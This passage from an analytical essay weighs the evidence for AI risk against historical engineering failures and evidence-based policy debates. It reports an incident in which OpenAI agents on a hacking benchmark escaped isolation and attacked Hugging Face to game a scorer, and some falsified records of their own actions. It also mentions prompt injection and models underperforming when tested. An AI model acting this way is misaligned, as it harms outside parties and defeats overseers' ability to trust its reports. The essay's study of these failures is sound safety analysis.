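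No AI company publishes anything similar for misuse of its chatbots. A company would have to report how many people sought dangerous help, how many received it, and how many went on to use it. The last figure would be very hard to get.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious near miss so far began on July 8, 2026, when OpenAI started running tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, on ExploitGym, a set of problems that tests hacking skill. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct what happened next. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits.

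OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. By July 13 they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had been given impossible problems because of an accidental flaw in the test. The agents' written reasoning showed that they already had a way to produce the answers, and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early reports had instead described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. Some agents noted that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

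In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents falsified part of the record of their own actions. The examples were all small, but they are worrying for anyone who relies on such records to tell whether an agent has misbehaved.

The attack on Hugging Face peaked between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. The next day, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An internal alert went off at OpenAI on July 19. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

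Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access for outsiders, but their account has limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say they noted in the report any removal that was important to their conclusions. There was too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access that American air accident investigators get, and wanted the law to require it if companies refuse.

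### Warning shot or contained event

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack a "major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one we get. Kahn (2026) argued in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that the attack should make every company rethink how it secures its agents. Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, asked OpenAI for far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

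Platformer collected several dismissive reactions from social media, including a claim that the incident was a marketing stunt. That claim is hard to believe, since OpenAI had lost control of its models and attacked a partner without noticing for days.

Newport, a computer scientist, makes a more serious version of this argument in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He thinks AI companies are nowhere near superintelligence, and points out that millions of software developers use AI agents every day "with minimal issues". In his view, OpenAI took an ordinary technology, removed its restrictions and ran a reckless experiment, as if a car maker had sent a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway. He expects more "cyber mayhem" of this kind, all of it avoidable, but no catastrophe.

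Newport is right that the conditions were unusual. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, some had far larger computing budgets, and the hardest problems may have had no solution. But staff at AI companies run new models under conditions like these, so everyday use is a poor guide to what happens there. The programmer who blogs as antirez calls the outcome of the break-in "a joke", but expects the first serious AI accident to happen inside a leading company for much the same reason.

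"Contained" is also too generous, because OpenAI didn't know about the attack and so did not stop it. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why so many ended then. Hugging Face had to defend itself with Chinese open models because the leading American ones would not help. The damage was limited at least partly because the agents were looking for information about a test, and agents trying to do as much harm as possible would have met the same weak barriers.

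As with the Lion Air crash, the break-in was a "one-off" only if its causes were gone. OpenAI isolated models under test more tightly and began monitoring their reasoning and tool use more closely. In August it paused some training for two weeks. But in September another research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said it now trains those models without live internet access and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The second pause shows that the August fixes were incomplete and that OpenAI had become more willing to stop.

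### Normalization of deviance in AI agents

Some writers had been expecting an accident with AI agents, based on the lessons of Challenger. In Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to companies that let language models take actions without proper checks. Rehberger thinks software should treat all model output as untrusted, because models make mistakes and are open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. But because things usually go well, companies relax their checks and stop asking people to approve each action. They mistake "the absence of a successful attack" for good security. His examples of warning signs include agents that formatted hard drives and wiped a company's live database.

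Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, endorsed the essay and wondered whether anyone would care before an attack caused serious losses. A month later, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) forecast a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year. He takes this risk himself, giving agents almost unlimited control of his computer, and each time they don't wipe it he thinks, "oh, it's fine".

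Willison admits that every six months he predicts a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and that it has yet to happen. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't count as one, because no outsider had hijacked OpenAI's agents. The failed predictions should make him less confident about the timing, but how much they should reassure anyone else depends on how many skilled attackers have tried. If a developer runs an agent 1,000 times without damage, the upper bound on the rate of accidental damage is about 0.3% per run. But if no attacker targeted those runs, they provide no evidence about how the agent would handle an attack.

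Another objection is that people who have watched an agent do a routine job correctly hundreds of times have good reason to watch it less closely. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that people can keep control of AI, as they have with electricity and the internet, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Every burned O-ring on the shuttle was a clear departure from the booster's design, but many uses of AI agents have no such agreed standard, and vendors warn that their products make mistakes. Rehberger takes those warnings as a sign of the drift itself, since vendors tell customers that an agent might compromise their computers and still sell the agent. His argument is most convincing where a company had a rule, such as requiring a person to approve risky actions, and dropped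 it because nothing had gone wrong.

Normalization less clearly explains the break-in at Hugging Face. Vaughan's theory is about people who see warning signs and get used to them, whereas OpenAI's staff seem to have missed many of the signs. But they knew that models often cheat on tests. OpenAI described fighting this as a constant effort and said it had patched most of the tricks it found, though some still got through. Reuters, quoted by Platformer, also reported earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected, but did not establish whether these were related to the attack. If staff knew about those cases and carried on with similar tests, the comparison with Challenger is much stronger.

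## Which features of the historical arguments recur in AI

The Hugging Face break-in resembles Challenger in some ways but not others, and the same is true of most comparisons between AI and the earlier cases. These comparisons are easier to judge one feature at a time. The first table covers the historical cases, and the second covers the three kinds of evidence about AI. "Disputed" means the evidence is mixed or the answer depends on which part of the case is considered.

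| Feature | Challenger | Thalidomide | 737 MAX | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little exposure | Present: 24 flights | Disputed: few pregnancies in Merrell's trial, but thousands in Europe | Present: almost no flights with a false sensor reading | Present in 1978: about 250 investigations |
| Detector unable to see the harm | Absent: engineers inspected the joints | Present: nobody compared birth defects with mothers' drugs | Disputed: nobody could miss a crash, but Boeing had not tested ordinary crews | Absent: the polyoma test would probably have shown infection |
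| Record from different conditions | Present: no earlier launch below 53°F | Present: rodents and late pregnancy | Present: sensors had worked on nearly every flight | Absent for K-12: tests assumed that containment had failed |
| Borrowed record | Present: the Titan rocket | Absent: the same drug, though in other countries | Present: older 737s | Disputed: sound for K-12, weaker for other organisms |
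| System changed after analysis | Present: a higher leak-check pressure | Absent: the same drug throughout | Present: a stronger MCAS | Absent for K-12 |
| Near misses read as reassurance | Present: burned O-rings as a "safety factor" | Absent: Grünenthal denied the nerve damage instead | Disputed: officials called a crash, not a near miss, a "one-off" | Absent: Curtiss reported that bacteria survived longer than expected |
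| Producer holding the data | Present: NASA and Thiokol | Present: Grünenthal and Merrell | Present: Boeing's simulator result | Disputed: the NIH funded and policed the work, but others could repeat it |
| Doubters asked to prove danger | Present: the call before launch | Disputed: Merrell called the link unproven, but Kelsey made it show safety | Present: the FAA waited for a link between the crashes | Absent: researchers had to justify their experiments |

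| Feature | Tests for biological weapons | Tests of computer intrusion | Record in wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little exposure | Present: the largest trial could miss a doubling of success | Present: few early runs had a large enough budget | Disputed: a billion users, but an unknown number of serious attempts |
| Detector unable to see the harm | Disputed: testers look for the ability, but may not draw it out | Disputed: small budgets hid abilities, but AISI caught Astra's before release | Present: outsiders cannot see most misuse |
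| Record from different conditions | Present: novices working alone | Disputed: no live defenders, which makes failure more informative | Present: mostly harmless requests to models with safeguards |
| Borrowed record | Disputed: the trials used old models, but developers test new ones too | Absent: AISI tests new models directly | Present: much of the record belongs to weaker models |
| System changed after analysis | Disputed: experts mostly used an early version of Mythos 5.1 | Present: a later Mythos Preview did better under the same name | Present: companies replace models within months |
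| Near misses read as reassurance | Absent: inconclusive tests led to safeguards | Absent: Google DeepMind treated a passed alert threshold as a warning | Disputed: some people dismissed the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI tightened its controls |
| Producer holding the data | Present: developers run most of the tests | Disputed: AISI publishes results, but needs access to unreleased models | Present: developers hold the logs |
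| Doubters asked to prove danger | Disputed: developers add safeguards without proof, but decide when to remove them | Absent: OpenAI warned of a "Critical" rating before it was sure | Present: sceptics cite the lack of a catastrophe |

### The features that matter most

Counting the features marked "present" is a poor way to judge a case. Thalidomide has fewer than Challenger or the MAX, but it harmed far more people because for years nobody could connect the birth defects with the drug. Recombinant DNA had little exposure in 1978, but good tests made up for it.

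Detection deserves the most weight because exposure to even a billion users provides no reassurance about a harm that nobody would notice or trace to AI. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), major developers scored an average of only 15% in 2024 on an index of how much they disclose about their models' effects after release.

The record of wide use shares six of the eight features, as many as the 737 MAX. This makes it a weak argument against the risk of catastrophic misuse, though its conclusion could still be true. The biologists who saw no risk in recombinant DNA in 1975 turned out to be right, although the record at the time proved very little.

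Formal testing of AI models compares favorably with the historical failures, especially in how developers treat near misses. NASA's managers took partly burned seals as evidence of a safety margin, while AI developers have more often taken a model's partial success on a dangerous task as a reason to add safeguards or test again.

Standards can also slip when companies change their rules. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, most of them based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, and several measured the risk of a model relative to their competitors' models. If each company accepts slightly more risk than the last one did,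 the risk accepted across the industry could grow substantially without any company making a large change. This would resemble the shuttle programme, where each flight's damage became the standard for the next.

The scores measure companies' written commitments, which may differ from what they do. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored only 54%.

### Differences that help and differences that hurt

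AI evaluators deliberately search for the danger. Grünenthal did not give thalidomide to pregnant animals before selling it, whereas AISI spent five months building a network for models to attack. In this respect the best AI tests resemble the polyoma experiment. But AI models, unlike mice, sometimes behave differently because they are in an experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that some have underperformed on evaluations in experiments. It also warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly if the testers had little access or time.

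Developers sometimes publish findings that count against them. Anthropic admitted that placing Mythos 5 below its higher biological threshold was a much less clear judgement than before, and OpenAI gave its own models the worst possible rating for hacking. Such admissions are more believable than reassurances because companies have less to gain from them. But they do not show that companies publish everything. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them.

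Being open about a danger isn't enough to prevent a disaster either. NASA described the joint's second seal as unreliable in its own files, and the official who placed a launch constraint on the shuttle then repeatedly waived it. A developer could similarly publish an alarming result and release the model anyway. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after rating it "Critical", though with tighter safeguards.

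Companies replace AI models quickly, which leaves each one little time to build up a record. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's latest model for only ten weeks. Airlines flew the MAX for 17 months before its first fatal accident, and even that was not enough to show that it was safe. But a company can withdraw a closed model in a day, while thalidomide stayed in people's medicine cabinets after it came off the market. Open models lack this advantage because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall them.

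The largest difference is that much of the feared harm from AI depends on human intent. A seal fails at some rate at a given temperature regardless of intent, whereas an attacker looks for the conditions under which safeguards fail and then keeps using them. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 to get dangerous help from a model succeeds. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would have about a 5% chance of producing at least one success. But if one person finds a working method and posts it online, the next 50 people may all succeed. The rule of three assumes a steady failure rate, so it can give a badly misleading bound here.

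Harm can also be less likely when someone has to intend it. Very few people want to start an epidemic, and the police can catch some of those who do, whereas cold weather affects every seal on the launch pad. Historical engineering failures are therefore a better guide to accidents with AI agents than to terrorism. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone wanting them to.

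### The dispute over waiting for evidence

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated developers of the most expensive AI models. He wrote that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress from California had urged him to veto the bill, arguing that little scientific evidence suggested advanced models would cause mass casualties.

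Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent people from collecting the evidence they need. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and industry funds much of the research. If governments wait for proof from this system, they will tend to neglect dangers that are new or hard to measure.

Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, hire outside assessors or report incidents. The paper accepts that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. Casper and colleagues think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce information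 and the main burden they impose is paperwork.

The historical cases give this proposal mixed support. Better record-keeping would have exposed thalidomide's harms much earlier, and the drug laws of 1962 reflected this. But NASA's reviews, waivers and problem reports documented the O-ring damage in detail, and managers still misread it. Process rules help most when nobody has looked for the harm, and less when people misread evidence they already have.

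Casper and colleagues use Challenger to argue that the evidence can look good until disaster strikes. They count Challenger's own nine successful launches, while the whole shuttle fleet had made 24. But the evidence had not looked good, because engineers kept finding burned seals. The case better supports examining evidence carefully than distrusting it.

After his veto, Newsom asked three California scholars for a report on AI policy. One of its lead writers, Rishi Bommasani, was also the first author of a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise for setting a high standard of evidence and for failing to disclose some authors' ties to industry. Yet the California report, published in June 2025, comes close to Casper and colleagues' position. Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, not only harm that has already happened.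 They write that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do great damage. They also recommend more disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm.

Both works compare AI with tobacco. A 1954 study found a 52% higher death rate among smokers, but cigarette companies spent decades telling the public that the science was unsettled. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The California report states that the comparison is not meant to suggest AI companies have the same motives. Some commenters on a draft argued that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco companies were, because they publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models.

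The comparison has a more basic weakness, because tobacco companies denied harm that researchers had already measured, while much of the dispute about AI concerns catastrophes that have not happened. Climate change is a closer comparison because that dispute was also about predictions. According to the California report, ExxonMobil's researchers projected future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. But those researchers had a well-tested physical theory of how carbon dioxide warms the planet, and nobody has a comparable theory of what a new AI model will be able to do or how people will use it.

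Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of early restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that a rule based on anticipated harm needs a stronger justification than one based on demonstrated harm. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but object more strongly to a restriction when a less restrictive alternative exists, such as making society better able to withstand an attack. In an earlier essay for the institute, they call reducing uncertainty a "first-rate policy goal" and warn that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make matters worse.

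Even these opponents agree that finding out more is valuable. They disagree about what to do in the meantime, largely because they disagree about whether people will be able to learn from small failures before a large one. Aviation became safer partly through the study of accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that this approach is adequate for AI, since some of its harms could be global or irreversible. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will behave like earlier technologies, there should be time to correct mistakes.

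Bengio and colleagues call the problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt ineffective or harmful rules if they act early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they note that models improve from month to month while major laws usually take years. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued, the tasks would become about 34 times as long while a legislature spent two years on a bill. A government that waits for strong evidence before drafting a law has to allow for both the wait and the time needed to pass the law.

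### Do the comparisons depend on hindsight?

Anyone who reads Boisjoly's memo today already knows what happened to Challenger. The warning stands out because a disaster followed, and few people reread warnings that came to nothing. This makes past managers look more foolish than they were, and it is related to the selection problem of studying only disasters.

Suppose that one large engineering programme in 100 ends in disaster, and that a search of the files would turn up a written warning in every programme that ended in disaster and in a fifth of those that ended safely. A programme with a warning then has about a 5% chance of disaster, almost five times the average. Managers who expected such a programme to succeed would usually be right, but the added risk could easily justify another test.

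A fairer way to judge past decisions is to use only what people could have known at the time. Kelsey could see that Merrell had no data on pregnancy and asked for some, though she didn't predict missing limbs and nobody could reasonably have expected her to. NASA already had the records of undamaged flights that showed the effect of temperature. Three months before the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA had forecast 15 crashes from MCAS. The objection doesn't apply to these criticisms because they concern gaps that people noticed, or could have noticed, before they knew the outcome.

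The list of features is vulnerable to hindsight bias because people chose them after seeing them in disasters. The features may be just as common in arguments about technologies that turned out to be safe. A better test would have people look for these features in many old safety arguments without knowing how each case ended. If the features were equally common among successes and failures, finding them in arguments about AI would not be evidence of danger. But some features weaken a safety argument regardless of the historical cases, such as relying on a test that cannot detect the harm in question.

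### Proof of safety and unlimited precaution

No number of clean trials can prove that a danger is absent. If developers had to provide such proof, they could never release anything, and Berg's plan to wait until the risk of the SV40 experiment was "nonexistent" would have postponed it forever. Critics reasonably worry that precaution has no stopping point.

A rule can avoid this by setting a limit on risk instead of demanding certainty. Suppose a safety check costs C each time someone uses a system, and would prevent a loss of L if the system failed. The check is worth its cost when the probability of failure p satisfies

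p × L > C, or p > C/L.

If the check costs $10 and a failure would cost $10,000, the check is worth keeping while the failure rate is above one in 1,000. By the rule of three, about 3,000 independent trials without a failure would justify dropping it.

The objection applies again when the possible loss is enormous. If a failure would lose $10 billion, the same $10 check is worthwhile at any failure rate above one in a billion, and testers would need three billion clean trials to justify dropping it. As with aircraft software, testing alone cannot supply that much evidence, so the argument for safety has to include some understanding of how the system works, or other barriers to the harm. Precautions that do significant harm themselves, such as the biology safeguards that blocked legitimate research, also need a stronger case than those that do little.

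Lawyers distinguish a strong form of the precautionary principle from a weak one. In the strong form, whoever creates a possible irreversible danger must show that the activity is safe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this form to AI developers, following a dissenting judge in a nuclear testing case who reasoned that the party creating a threat often holds most of the information about it. The weak form, which the paper also describes, allows governments to restrict an activity under uncertainty but does not require them to. This avoids the objection that precaution has no limit, but it leaves open when a government should use that power.

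*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that governments should decide how much risk is tolerable and developers should demonstrate that they are within the limit. This would stop a company from choosing both the standard and the evidence. Developers could do this with a safety case, a method that British nuclear regulation formally introduced in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition, which requires evidence that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for the shuttle in mild weather would therefore not have covered a launch near freezing.

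Some researchers doubt that AI developers can meet such a demand. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) cites an estimate that developers have less than a 20% chance of producing safety cases that justify high confidence, and that they would be unlikely to stop building larger models if they failed. If that estimate is right, a strict rule might lead companies to write weak safety cases or ignore the rule. This is a serious practical problem, but the low odds are also a reason to doubt any company that claims high confidence now.

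### Who gets to check the evidence

Shifting the burden of proof to developers does little good if nobody else can examine their evidence. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) reports that most outside evaluators had black-box access, meaning they could send a model questions and read its answers. They had little information about how the company had built or tested the model, and often had only days to work. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

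The paper proposes three levels of access for evaluators. Black-box access with basic information might be enough for a minor update. For a model with much greater abilities, evaluators would also see some of its internal workings and more of the company's own results. At the highest level, they would have comprehensive information and full access to the model's internals, including the ability to fine-tune it. Charnock and colleagues recommend considering this level when a release decision depends on the evaluation.

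Suppose a few days of black-box testing would catch a dangerous model half the time. A clean report would then halve the odds that the model is dangerous. If more time and fuller access raised the chance of catching it to 90%, a clean report would cut the odds to a tenth of what they were, assuming no false alarms. Longer, fuller access can also prevent false alarms, because evaluators have time to repeat a surprising test. But it also takes up developers' staff time and creates more opportunities for secrets to leak. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with the kinds of controls auditors already accept in other industries.

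Access improved later in the year. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

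Embedded evaluators could see warning signs that never reach a system card, such as a bad result on an internal test. The Boeing test pilot's 2012 simulator result might have reached the FAA sooner if an embedded evaluator had been at the company. Unlike bank examiners, however, these evaluators have no legal powers and depend on agreements with the companies they examine. Delays also matter more for AI than for banks, because a report published ten weeks late may describe a model the company has already replaced.

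In December 2026 Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had also promised the White House that they would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027.

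These audits address a gap, since seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for internal audit. But checking whether a company follows its own procedures doesn't test whether its model is dangerous. FAA staff found that Boeing had complied with the rules when it certified MCAS. The AI companies' policies may also give auditors little to measure against, because all 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.
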